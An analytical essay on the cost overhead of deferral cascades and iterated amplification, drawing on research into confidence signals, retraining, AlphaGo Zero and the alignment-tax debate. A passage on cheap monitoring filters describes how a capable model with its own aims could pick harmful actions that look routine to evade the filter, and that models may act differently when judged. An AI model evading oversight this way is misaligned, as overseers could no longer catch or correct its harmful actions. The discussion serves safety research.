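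A low deferral rate can let most errors through because models are often confident when they are wrong. On average across five types of error, GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its judgments, and those judgments contained 69% of its mistakes. Deferring only the other 12% would therefore miss more than two-thirds of the mistakes.

Calibration doesn't solve this problem. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right 90% of the time and an expensive one that is right 99% of the time. A signal that gives each of the cheap model's answers a 90% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. To reach 98% accuracy overall, the operator would have to send 88.9% of questions to the expensive model. Even if that model cost 25 times as much as the cheap one, the operator would save only about a tenth of the cost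 of using it for every question.

### Will the slow system do any better?

Finding the fast model's mistakes is only useful if the slow system can correct them. Bouchard derives a formula that takes both into account. It compares deferring the most doubtful answers with deferring the same number at random, and averages the gain in accuracy over all deferral rates from 0 to 100%. For two models, the average gain is:

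*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)(*S*₁ − ½) − *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)(*S*₂ − ½)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the accuracies of the cheap and expensive models. *S*₁ is the AUROC of the cheap model's signal for its own mistakes, and *S*₂ is the AUROC of the same signal for the expensive model's mistakes. A high *S*₂ reduces the gain because the signal then selects questions that the expensive model will also get wrong.

Suppose the cheap model is right 70% of the time and the expensive one 80%, and the signal has an AUROC of 0.9 for the cheap model's mistakes. If its AUROC for the expensive model's mistakes is 0.6, the average gain is 6.8 percentage points. If that AUROC is also 0.9, the gain falls to 2 points. A signal that mostly measures how hard a question is for both models adds little, even if it predicts the cheap model's mistakes very well.

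Bouchard tested simulated signals that all predicted the first model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.9 but depended to different degrees on difficulty shared by all the models. On TriviaQA questions, relying as heavily as possible on shared difficulty cut the gain over random deferral from 5.7 points to 2. On competition mathematics, it turned a 3.9-point gain over random deferral into a 1.1-point loss.

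Questions that are hard for both the fast model and the slow system could be a bigger problem for iterated amplification, because the two share many gaps in knowledge. Developers should therefore test whether a deferral signal identifies questions on which amplification helps, not just questions the fast model gets wrong.

### Setting the thresholds

A cascade with several models needs a confidence threshold at each stage except the last. Bouchard shows how to divide a fixed budget among these thresholds. At the best setting, the gain in accuracy per unit of further cost, including the cost of every later model that may run, is the same at every threshold.

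The operator should adjust the deferral thresholds until an extra dollar spent at each would produce the same number of additional right answers. For example, if deferring more at the first threshold would produce three more right answers per dollar, and the last dollar spent at the second produced one, the operator should defer more at the first and less at the second. A search based on this rule came within 0.12 points of the test accuracy of a search through every possible setting.

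The theorem covers a chain of models, but similar reasoning applies to a slow system that can defer its own sub-questions. An operator should avoid spending heavily on small details when the same money could correct more mistakes in the main answer.

Bouchard then asked how many models a cascade needs. The experiment used eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, and five benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, trivia, short factual questions and programming. It compared nine deferral signals. Five came directly from the probabilities a model gave to the words it wrote. Two were trained to predict whether the current model was right, and two to predict whether the next model would do better.

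For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used half the questions to choose the best models and thresholds, then tested the choice on the other half. Bouchard repeated this with 50 random splits. Cascades of up to two models were, on average, 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget. The gains were largest on the short factual questions.

Allowing more than two models in a cascade failed to improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. In the worst case, allowing five models reduced accuracy by about 4.5 points, because having more options made it easier to choose a combination that had done well by luck. But this doesn't fully explain why extra models helped so little. When Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, which removes that penalty, a third model still added at most 0.9 points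 at any budget.

Better signals made a third model more useful. The third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks when the simulated signals had an AUROC of 0.9 and depended only on each model's own mistakes. The gains disappeared when the signals also reflected shared difficulty.

For an amplified system, this suggests that developers should improve the deferral signal before adding a medium-cost stage between the fast and slow systems. The evidence is indirect, since Bouchard studied separate models and average accuracy. But an extra stage would also need its own threshold and tests.

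### How to misjudge a signal

An escalation signal can look much more useful than it is. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) studied a signal computed by asking the small model the same question ten times and measuring how much its answers differ in meaning. Their small and large models were versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters.

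On made-up arithmetic problems, the signal had an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another. A rule that counted digits and operations in the question scored 0.84 and 0.83, so the signal's ten model calls added little or nothing to what the question already showed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the signal scored 0.87 and beat a measure of difficulty taken from the worked solution, which scored 0.65.

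The result also depends on what the signal is used to predict. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.87 for finding questions the small model got wrong, but 0.73 for finding those that the small model got wrong and the large model got right. Deferral corrects an answer only in the second case. In a small sample from PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the large model got 72% of the questions wrong, and the small model got all of those wrong too. No deferral signal could have helped much on this sample, because neither model could answer most of the questions.

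Results from small pilots can also be unreliable. A signal based on the small model's confidence in its words had an AUROC of 0.86 on 15 questions, but 0.43 on 96 questions of the same type, which is worse than guessing.

Repeated sampling is also expensive. Pishehvar and colleagues used parameter counts as a rough guide to price and assumed that one call to the large model cost as much as 12 calls to the small one. With ten samples per question and a deferral rate of 56%, the system cost as much as 16.7 small-model calls per question, or 39% more than always using the large model.

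Five samples worked almost as well as ten. Using five samples and the small model's confidence, the system deferred 40% of questions at a cost of 9.8 calls and scored 50.8%, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone. That is a good result for an operator whose alternative is the large model, but the five samples alone cost five times as much as a rival's single fast call.

Pishehvar and colleagues also tried looking up similar past questions to see whether the large model had answered them correctly. This costs much less than repeated sampling. It predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.91 on the made-up arithmetic problems, but only 0.52 on GSM8K. The method worked on the arithmetic problems because their wording showed how difficult they were, which made it easy to find past questions of the same difficulty. The researchers predicted the drop before they ran the GSM8K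 test.

### When more deferral lowers accuracy

Sending more questions to a stronger model doesn't always produce better answers. In the GSM8K test with ten samples, accuracy peaked when the system deferred 56% of questions:

| Deferral rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% |
| 29% | 46.8% |
| 56% | 52.8% |
| 77% | 51.6% |
| 89% | 49.6% |
| 100% | 48.4% |

The large model was better overall, but it sometimes got questions wrong that the small model had got right. About 4% of deferrals replaced a right answer with a wrong one at a deferral rate of 56%, and 8.5% did at a rate of 89%.

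Liu and colleagues built cascades from cheap AI judges that return a verdict and a probability without an explanation. For factual contradictions, invented facts and conflicts with source material, balanced accuracy peaked at lower deferral rates, when the first judge deferred 20% to 30% of cases, and fell as that judge deferred more. At the peak, the cascades were 1.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than their best single judge.

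Unusually, the strongest judge in these cascades went first and passed its least certain cases to weaker ones, so a decline at high deferral rates is less surprising than it would be with a stronger judge second. It is more interesting that weaker judges could help at all, though they didn't help with every type of error. For logical contradictions, the best deferral rate was zero, and for failures to follow instructions, deferring 10% brought no clear improvement.

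An amplified system's accuracy could peak in a similar way if people or sub-questions introduce mistakes that the fast model would have avoided. The most accurate setting would not necessarily be the safest. If the slow system's extra mistakes are harmless and the fast model's remaining mistakes are dangerous, it could be worth deferring more often and losing some accuracy to avoid the dangerous ones.

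### Why alignment needs a stricter threshold

Commercial cascades are usually designed to keep most of the expensive model's average score. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that this target can permit many more errors than it seems to. If the expensive model is right 99% of the time, keeping 95% of its score means being right about 94% of the time, so the error rate rises nearly sixfold, from 1% to 5.95%.

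That may be acceptable in a service that suggests search terms, but not in an agent that can transfer money. In the opening example, moving to the stricter setting added the cost of 4,140 fast calls for each extra error it caught. At a tenth of a cent per fast call, that is about $4, a small price for preventing a mistaken $5,000 transfer, provided the slow system corrects the mistake.

The worst errors may also be the hardest to detect. Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), notes that the failures left after training tend to occur in rare or unfamiliar situations. A deferral signal most needs to be reliable in these situations, but developers have the least data from them to train and test it.

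Subtle errors are also hard to catch. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the Perplexity judge caught 96% of answers with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one error. A single wrong figure in an otherwise careful payment order could easily belong to the second group.

Proving that a strict threshold works is also expensive. If 1% of inputs lead to a serious error, a developer needs to check about 10,000 answers to find 100 errors. Even if the signal catches 99 of those, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 95%, in which case it would miss five times as many errors as the developer intended.

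Elbakoury and colleagues suggest setting a separate quality standard for each important group of inputs, to prevent concentrated failures like the one in their medication example. Where a case must always go to the stronger system, they recommend an explicit rule, since a quality standard might still allow the fast model to handle it. Such rules can raise the deferral rate even when the fast model seems confident.

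### Using a cheap first filter

Google DeepMind suggests reducing the cost of strict oversight by running a series of checks. The first is a cheap filter with high recall and low precision, which means it catches nearly all the bad cases but most of the cases it flags are fine. More expensive and more precise checks then cover only the flagged cases. The proposal concerns monitoring an AI's actions, but a developer could use the same structure for deferral.

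Suppose the first filter uses the stricter setting from the example, which catches 99% of errors and flags 30.7% of inputs. A second check on each flagged input takes two fast calls, catches 95% of the remaining errors and clears 90% of the false alarms. The slow system now receives 3.9% of inputs, and the added cost falls from 4.6 fast calls per input to 1.2. The share of errors caught falls from 99% to 94% because each check can miss some.

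Part of this saving comes from accepting more missed errors. Under the bell-curve assumption, a single filter with an AUROC of 0.98 could catch 94% of errors for about 1.5 fast calls per input, so the second check saves only about a fifth. That saving would shrink if both checks relied on the same features, because the second would then clear fewer false alarms. Bouchard's results on longer cascades are a reason to test this before building several stages.

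Judging possible harm as well as possible error could save more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends light checks for low-consequence actions and closer checks for actions that are both consequential and hard to assess. *The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022) similarly proposes that an AI agent that sets its own subgoals should ask a person for approval only when a measure of potential harm is high, because most subgoals are harmless.

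Suppose every serious error in the example falls within the 5% of inputs that could cause real damage, and the operator can identify those inputs for free. Applying the stricter setting only to them would still catch 99% of serious errors, but would defer 2.2% of all inputs instead of 30.7%. The added cost would be a third of a fast call per input. This improvement depends on recognizing dangerous inputs in advance, because nothing else checks a dangerous action that the measure of harm rates as harmless.

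With both methods, a sufficiently capable model could also fool a low-compute filter. If the model has developed aims of its own, it may learn which actions pass and choose harmful ones that look routine. The danger is greater when the filter relies on the fast model's own confidence, because the model then helps decide whether anyone checks its work. The filter's 99% success rate would measure its performance on honest mistakes and might be a poor predictor of its performance against deliberate evasion.

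Google DeepMind acknowledges that a model may behave differently because it knows another system is judging it. Its plan suggests testing judges with artificial failures, made by slightly altering real examples so that a judge cannot easily tell a test from a real case. This should expose a judge that generally ignores some kind of bad behavior. The tests could still miss a failure that depends on one unusual feature of the input, because testers may never think to include it.

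## Does the deferral rate fall as the fast model is retrained?

Retraining can greatly lower the deferral rate if the questions stay the same, but results vary widely between tasks. In one set of experiments, the share of inputs that reached the expensive model started at 100% and averaged between 9% and 81% over the whole run. Some questions may never be answerable in a single call, and users may ask harder ones as the model improves.

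### The hopeful argument

When the fast model defers, the slow system produces an answer that developers can use for training. After the next round of distillation, the fast model should be able to answer similar questions itself. If each round teaches it to answer half the questions it still defers, a deferral rate of 20% falls below 1% after five rounds.

This assumes that the model can eventually learn everything it defers. Suppose instead that 4% of questions always need the slow system, and that each round removes half of the other deferrals:

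| Rounds of retraining | Deferral rate if the model can learn everything | Deferral rate if 4% of questions always need the slow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4% |

With a cost ratio of 10, the overhead after five rounds is 6% in the first case and 45% in the second. Further training barely helps in the second case, because the overhead cannot fall below 40%. A steep early drop in the deferral rate is therefore weak evidence about the eventual cost.

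False alarms can also keep the rate up, unless developers update the deferral signal along with the model.

### Systems that learn from what they defer

In *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2024) tracked how often two small models deferred to a large one as they learned from it. A simple statistical classifier received each input first and could defer to the small language model BERT, which could defer to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Whenever GPT-3.5 answered, the smaller models trained on its answer. GPT-3.5 handled all of the first 160 film reviews, but only about 30% of reviews by the time the system had seen around 4,000.

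The totals for the four tasks imply these average rates, including the expensive early period:

| Task | Share of inputs that reached GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Spotting hate speech in forum posts | 9.5% |
| Deciding whether a film review is positive | 29% |
| Naming the emotion in a passage | 66% |
| Checking factual claims | 81% |

Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of GPT-3.5's on all four tasks. Part of the decline in the deferral rate was built in, because the system sends some inputs straight to GPT-3.5 at random and does so less often over time. The operator also chooses how heavily to weigh cost against accuracy. Still, the gap between hate speech and fact-checking suggests that the deferral rate depends heavily on the task. On the emotion task, BERT's share was still growing when the data ended, so a longer run might have lowered the rate further. Even a rate of 9.5% would mean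 an overhead of 95% at a cost ratio of 10.

A fast model can also learn without retraining. In *From Deferral to Learning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the strong model write a reusable strategy each time it solved a deferred question. When a similar question came up, the system added the two most relevant strategies to the weak model's prompt. On school mathematics problems generated from shared templates, the average deferral rate was 30.8%, compared with 59.4% for a cascade that didn't learn. On GSM8K, which has no built-in variants, the rate was 35.5% with learning and 37.0% without. Medical exam questions had no built-in variants either, but the rate was 2.6% with learning and 18.7% without.

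To reach these lower rates, the weak model had to read the strategies, which more than doubled the number of tokens it processed in every test. That alone could mean an overhead of more than 100% compared with a competing system that makes one plain call to a fast model. The reported cost savings seem to exclude these extra tokens, since in all eight tests the savings fall between the reductions in the strong model's input and output tokens. The thresholds were also lenient. On the templated problems, the target accuracy for the answers the weak model kept was only 40%.

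### Answering in one call what used to take many

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, come closer to iterated amplification because one model, Llama-2-70B-chat, was both teacher and student. They ran it with slow, multi-step methods, then trained it to give the final answers directly. Each cell shows the score and the average number of tokens the model wrote:

| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | Direct answer after distillation |
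|---|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two replies is better | 32.0%, 4 tokens | 49.1%, 2,118 tokens | 58.4%, 4 tokens |
| Answering trivia questions with biased wording | 51.6%, 165 tokens | 76.0%, 147 tokens | 81.3%, 56 tokens |
| Tracking a series of coin flips | 56.1%, 62 tokens | 77.2%, 112 tokens | 75.7%, 50 tokens |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.6%, 57 tokens | 52.8%, 270 tokens | 7.1%, 18 tokens |

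The slow method for judging replies is a small amplified system in which the model lists criteria, scores the replies on each one in a separate call, and merges the scores. The distilled model agreed with human judges more often than the slow method did, probably in part because its training data excluded verdicts that changed when the replies swapped places. A developer could reasonably stop deferring these judgments to the slow method.

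On school mathematics, distillation achieved nothing. A service for such questions would have to defer about as often after training as before.

Researchers have since found better ways to train models to skip steps. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Deng and colleagues, who removed the written steps a few at a time. This worked for multiplying numbers, which models had struggled to learn directly. Researchers have also applied the approach to longer and messier tasks. *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) reports that reasoning improved two models' scores by 3.3 and 9.9 points, and that the final models achieved these gains without writing out any reasoning. Written reasoning took 12.4 times as many output tokens on average.

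Long reasoning is still useful. According to *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), switching on the thinking mode of Qwen3-4B, a small recent model, substantially raised its accuracy on difficult science questions and nearly tripled the length of its output.

Skipping steps can make a model less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks to keep a running total that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. The networks first wrote down every intermediate total, then gradually fewer. As they wrote down fewer, their accuracy fell on sequences generated differently from the training data.

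A retrained model may need to defer more often on unusual questions even as it needs to defer less often on ordinary ones. If its confidence doesn't reflect that, the measured deferral rate will fall while errors on unusual questions rise.

### What a single call cannot do

Evans and colleagues give a more basic reason to expect a limit. No model can, in general, compress an exponentially growing tree of calls into one call. If every question splits into ten, six levels of splitting produce a million questions at the bottom, and a seventh produces ten million. A single call to a given network does about the same amount of arithmetic for all questions of the same length, so at some depth one call can no longer do the tree's computation unless the problem has a shortcut.

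Many problems have a shortcut. For example, a network can add 25 numbers in five rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, instead of going through them in order. Tsilivis and colleagues cite a proof that comparable shortcuts exist for any process that moves step by step between a limited number of states. In their experiments, wide networks learned to skip steps more reliably than deep ones of the same size. This suggests that the networks were finding such shortcuts rather than carrying out the original steps in successive layers.

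An approximate answer is often good enough, too. Evans and colleagues note that AlphaZero's network doesn't play perfectly but is still impressive by human standards. Their argument rules out compressing every tree exactly, but it doesn't show what share of customers' questions would resist compression, and that share sets the minimum deferral rate.

For some tasks, developers can replace the model call with ordinary software. *Program Distillation* (2026) describes turning a language model's abilities into programs that run without a model. A short program can multiply large numbers exactly, which the small network in Evans and colleagues' example could not do. But if a problem has no shortcut, a program can't avoid exponential work either. A rival could also use the same program.

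Missing knowledge also limits what retraining can do, because distillation can't teach the fast model a fact that the slow system lacks too. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that thinking mode improved most models' factual accuracy, but not that of two Qwen3 models on SimpleQA. An operator can save money by not deferring questions that neither system has the knowledge to answer, but the answers will still be wrong.

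### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero shows how much a slow process can still add after extensive distillation. Its network trained for about 40 days on 29 million games, learning to predict the moves that its own search preferred. After that training, searching before each move still added 2,130 Elo points. Silver and colleagues write that a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. By extrapolation, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

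The network had nevertheless learned a great deal. Choosing each move in a single call, it scored only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan searched before every move and ran on 176 graphics processors.

Whether the deferral rate falls depends on the standard users expect. A user satisfied with AlphaGo Fan's level would hardly need the search anymore, but one who wanted the strongest available play would still need it, because each improvement in the network also improves the search. The same is true of iterated amplification, where developers build each slow system from the latest model. If rivals offer slow modes, customers will probably expect the higher standard.

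The search also used a lot of compute. During the first training run, it ran 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds, and each simulation required roughly one call to the network. In the rating tournament it had 5 seconds per move, so it probably used thousands of times as much compute as a single network call.

However, a rating gap doesn't measure the deferral rate. If a player makes 100 moves in a game and each has a 1% chance of being a decisive mistake, about 63% of games will contain at least one such mistake, even though 99% of the moves are fine. Searching only in the dangerous positions might recover much of the lost strength, but the program would have to recognize them. AlphaGo Zero searched on every move, so its ratings can't show how well this would work.

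Chess programs have a similar gap. With search, Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Its network alone has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, well below the best human players. In the comparisons reported in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Leela's search ran 400 simulations per move, so it used roughly 400 times as much compute as the network alone.

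Copying a search may not be the best way to train a network that has to play without one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that Leela's training games were played with search, but the network makes different moves and reaches different positions when it plays without search. They trained the network for about 2,000 more steps on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed about the same or improved slightly.

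The puzzles that the retrained network newly solved were near misses for the original network, which had given the winning move at least about a 5% chance in each. If other models learn in the same way, retraining will remove the easiest deferrals first and leave the harder ones. But in 71% of the original network's failures, the winning move was its second choice, so a short search that compared only the top two moves might fix many of them with a small fraction of the usual compute.

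Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version on puzzles alone. It made the largest gains on tactics but lost about 260 Elo points in play. A developer who measured deferral only on a narrow test could miss a similar decline outside it.

### The tenfold overseer

The cost formulas assume that the aligned system's fast model is as good as a rival's model of the same price. Wei Dai questioned this in an exchange with Christiano about reinforcement learning in which an overseer rates the model's actions. Dai asked why a model whose overseer is ten times as expensive to run should be able to compete with one trained on a simple goal.

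Christiano proposed reducing training cost by consulting the overseer less often. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the model, it should rate fewer than one action in ten. If it rates 50 of 1,000 actions, it adds the cost of 500 model runs, which raises the total by half. Christiano added that even a tenfold slowdown might matter less than giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well it works.

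Dai's deeper concern was how the trained model would use its capacity. A model with a simple goal might represent that goal accurately and use the rest of its capacity to look for good actions. A model trained by a resource-intensive overseer might have to approximate a much more complicated way of judging actions. Each action would then take more computation to evaluate, so the model could consider fewer of them, and it would have less capacity left for good rules of thumb.

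If Dai is right, developers could match the rival only by making the fast model larger or letting it defer more often. Retraining wouldn't necessarily close the gap, because the overseer also becomes more sophisticated in each round.

The objection is weaker when the model copies the slow system's answers, because it doesn't have to predict a judge's approval of every option. Copying worked well in the toy experiments by Christiano and his colleagues, but those tasks had short, exact solutions, so they hardly test whether a model can learn an overseer's broader judgment.

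### When users ask harder questions

Better models attract harder work. A lawyer who once used a model to summarize contracts may start asking it to draft them, and the overall deferral rate can then stay level even though the model has improved at everything. Suppose the imaginary service receives both routine and hard questions:

| | Routine questions | Hard questions | Overall deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
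| Before retraining | 900 a day, 5% deferred | 100 a day, 55% deferred | 10% |
| After retraining, same mix | 900 a day, 1% deferred | 100 a day, 30% deferred | 3.9% |
| After retraining, more hard questions | 700 a day, 1% deferred | 300 a day, 30% deferred | 9.7% |

An operator who looked only at the overall deferral rate on live questions would think retraining had barely worked. Retesting the model on a fixed set of old questions after each round would show the improvement, though the live rate would still determine the cost.

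Problems that are merely larger can have the same effect. Evans and colleagues cite a test in which a network answered 76% of school mathematics questions correctly when they resembled its training examples, but only 50% when the quantities went beyond its training range. A task with more steps also needs more consultations, even if the rate per step stays the same.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. The jump in use of reasoning models when GPT-5 arrived may reflect OpenAI's new router more than any change in what people asked. The jump still shows that use of a slow mode can grow quickly while the underlying models improve.

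Competing systems also face harder questions. If they use their own slow modes for most of the extra work, the aligned system's overhead need not increase, even if its deferral rate holds steady or rises.

### Does cheaper computing help?

Cheaper computing lowers the cost of both systems, so it leaves the cost ratio unchanged unless one gets cheaper faster than the other. Suppose a fast call costs 0.1 cents and a slow consultation costs 2 cents, for a ratio of 20. If all computing becomes ten times cheaper, the fast call costs 0.01 cents and the slow consultation 0.2 cents, and the ratio is still 20. At a deferral rate of 10%, the overhead is 200% before and after the change, although the extra cost per question falls from 0.2 cents to 0.02 cents.

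Improving only the fast model can raise the percentage overhead even as the average cost falls. If developers halve the original price of a fast call by distilling into a smaller network, while the slow system still costs 2 cents, the ratio of slow to fast cost doubles to 40. At the same deferral rate, the average cost falls from 0.3 cents to 0.25 cents, but the overhead relative to a rival that has made the same improvement and never defers rises from 200% to 400%.

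Retraining can also reduce the ratio for questions that still need deferral. Suppose a question splits into ten parts, and each part splits into ten more, so the slow system must answer 100 small questions. Once the fast model learns to answer the ten larger parts directly, the slow system needs only ten answers, plus the work of splitting the question and combining the answers. The deferral rate may stay the same, but each deferral costs roughly a tenth as much. Developers lose this saving if they use it to run deeper trees for harder questions.

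## How much extra cost can an aligned system bear?

How much extra an aligned system can cost depends on how much competition its developers face and whether their rivals bear the same expense. One way to judge the extra cost is to convert it into time. If the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, a system that costs 10% more than its rival will reach the rival's current price in about two weeks, and one that costs ten times as much will take about eleven months.

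### The case for a small overhead

In his slides *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) calls any AI system that works the benchmark. The goal is for researchers to be able to take the same ingredients and build an aligned version that is "nearly as efficient as the benchmark" and remains so as the ingredients improve.

If researchers can build an aligned system that costs little more than an unaligned one, developers have little reason to prefer the unaligned version. If they can't, Christiano expects developers to have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned AI to grow in influence. Society then has a legal and political problem, whose difficulty depends on the size of the extra cost. On this view, a 10% overhead is a partial success, because a modest subsidy or purchasing rule might cover it. A tenfold cost might require a ban that every major country enforces.

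The requirement to keep up with better ingredients is hard for a system that defers to meet. Suppose the fast model defers 1% of questions and each consultation takes as much compute as 10 fast calls, so the overhead is 10%. If the next fast model is so good that only a slow system with 100 calls can improve on its answers, the same deferral rate raises the overhead to 100%.

In an online discussion about safety and performance, Christiano granted that an aligned system would cost more to run, but an extra cost of 1,000% and one of 0.1% both seemed plausible to him. He accepted that everyday safety, such as preventing explosions, costs something. He was concerned with a narrower kind of failure, in which an AI system ends up controlling a large share of the world's resources, and he thought it less obvious that preventing this had to be expensive.

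Christiano's theoretical question is whether the overhead grows in proportion to the system's own cost (linear) or more slowly (sublinear). If the safeguards for a $1-an-hour system cost 50 cents an hour, linear overhead would mean that those for a $10,000-an-hour system cost $5,000 an hour. If the overhead instead grew with the square root of the system's cost, they would cost $50 an hour, or 0.5% of the system's cost. Christiano guessed that the overhead was sublinear, though he knew of a few obstacles that might produce a tight argument for linear overhead.

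The overhead from deferral grows linearly with the cost of running the model if the deferral rate and the cost of a consultation relative to a single call stay the same. A consultation that takes 20 calls costs 20 times as much as one call, whatever the model's size. The overhead is sublinear only if bigger models defer less often or need fewer calls per consultation. The price of a person's time, however, doesn't depend on the size of the model. A $20 review costs 2,000 times as much as a one-cent answer, but adds only 2% to the cost of a $1,000 research task.

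Wei Dai was more pessimistic. Dai thought that efficient aligned systems almost certainly could exist, but doubted that they could be aligned with complex human values without extra effort. Aligned systems would be more complicated, and so harder to design, maintain and protect from attack. Their developers would also have to preserve alignment each time they improved the design. These difficulties are mostly in building the system, so a proof that it could run as cheaply as its rival wouldn't address Dai's objection, because it could still arrive years later.

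### When cost decides the outcome

The extra cost that an aligned system can bear could vary widely between scenarios. Of the three that Kokotajlo describes, cost matters most in the one where AI gradually takes over the economy, because the values of the best-selling designs then shape the future.

Cost matters least in Kokotajlo's "FOOM" scenario, in which one project's AI improves so quickly that whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. The race is mainly to be first, so a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. Kokotajlo thinks a high overhead would be only a minor problem, because the leading project could probably attract enormous investment, perhaps through nationalization, and spend it on iterated amplification.

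In a third scenario, several powerful factions scheme against one another for almost a decade, and the faction with the best AI advisers wins. Quality matters much more than cost. A government with enough money could have its system defer every question to a slower one, but that won't necessarily help if the slower system's advice is worse than a rival's. Kokotajlo's first impression was that iterated amplification was weak on performance as well as cost, and only "decently" placed on date.

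A small overhead can also add up over a long competition. Kokotajlo notes that, given enough time, minor differences in cost and performance can outweigh luck. Suppose two groups begin with equal wealth and spend all of it on AI labor every year. The group with the cheaper AI doubles its wealth each year. The other group's AI has a 10% overhead, so it does about 91% as much work for the same money. If returns are proportional to work, that group's wealth grows by about 91% a year, and after ten years it has about 63% as much as the first group. With a 100% overhead, it would have about 6% as much.

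Few real competitions are this pure, because owners spend some of their wealth, returns fall as investment rises, and buyers care about more than price. Kokotajlo also thinks it plausible that AI systems gain little by sacrificing what people value. If so, systems that don't make that sacrifice would lose out only in an extremely intense competition.

Hubinger divides competitiveness differently, into training and performance. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead can use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. He considers both necessary because building nothing would be safe but wouldn't change what other developers do.

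Hubinger expects the version of iterated amplification that learns by imitation to be competitive to train for highly cognitive work, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Training could also stall if the model is too opaque to ever pass the overseer's inspection. The finished system's performance depends on whether people can always break down tasks they can't solve whole. If some problems need a flash of insight that no tree of people working on subtasks can reproduce, the system will fail at them however much its owner spends.

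Deferral lets a developer release a model sooner in exchange for a higher running cost. Suppose a final round of training would take two months and cut the deferral rate from 5% to 2%. With a cost ratio of 20, skipping that round before release means an overhead of 100% instead of 40%. A team that is about to lose its lead might accept this and finish the training later. This is reasonable only if the deferral signal catches the extra mistakes of the less trained model.

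### Agreements and laws

Some people would rather reduce competition between developers than lower the cost of alignment. If developers agreed to restrict dangerous AI, or governments required them to, an aligned system could cost far more than an unaligned one and still stay in use. A critic in the discussion about safety and performance argued for tackling the coordination problem "head-on".

Christiano replied that this was a good project and that he would like more people to work on it. He said he was continuing with the technical work himself because it had a reasonable chance of succeeding even if coordination failed, and because, if alignment turned out to be very costly, convincing evidence of that would help persuade AI researchers to coordinate. He conceded that the second reason would be much weaker if researchers could already agree to restrict access to AI that proved dangerous.

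In a later podcast interview, he said competitive pressure was, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. But he didn't think removing it would solve everything, because people would still want to be richer next year and many would use AI as soon as it was practical. He guessed that the problem might be a third as large without that pressure. He was also very uncertain whether developers could agree not to cut corners on safety.

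A law that covered every seller would help an aligned system compete by raising its rivals' costs. If all AI agents had to submit large bank transfers for a slow check, a company that already did so would have little or no extra cost relative to its rivals on those requests. The law wouldn't help against competitors it didn't reach, such as foreign companies or people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

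Cheaper alignment also makes such a law easier to enforce. With an overhead of 10%, a company that secretly drops the safeguards cuts its running costs by about 9%. If the safeguards make the system ten times as expensive, cheating saves 90%. The technical and political approaches therefore support each other, and a government can act before the overhead reaches zero.

### Overhead as a delay

An overhead of 100% sounds prohibitive in most industries. AI prices have been falling so quickly, however, that it may leave a product only a few months behind. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that since 2023 the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If that continues, and the aligned system's costs fall at the same rate as its rival's, the conversion is:

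Delay in years = ln(1 + overhead) / ln(13)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the overhead is a fraction, so 100% is 1. Christiano's two guesses for the extra running cost are 1,000%, which corresponds to a delay of about eleven months, and 0.1%, which corresponds to less than four hours.

An aligned system that costs more than its rival takes time to reach the price the rival charges today. The rival's price keeps falling in the meantime, so the overhead doesn't shrink. Suppose automating a certain job becomes worthwhile once it costs less than $1. If the aligned system costs twice as much as its rival, customers can use the rival for that job three months earlier, and those who always buy the cheapest adequate system never switch to the aligned one.

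By the same conversion, a developer three months ahead of everyone else on cost could add safeguards that double its costs and still match the market price, but this would use up its lead. Christiano doubted that early developers would have much room for such costs, because he expected the first very capable systems to appear in a world already full of AI that was almost as good.

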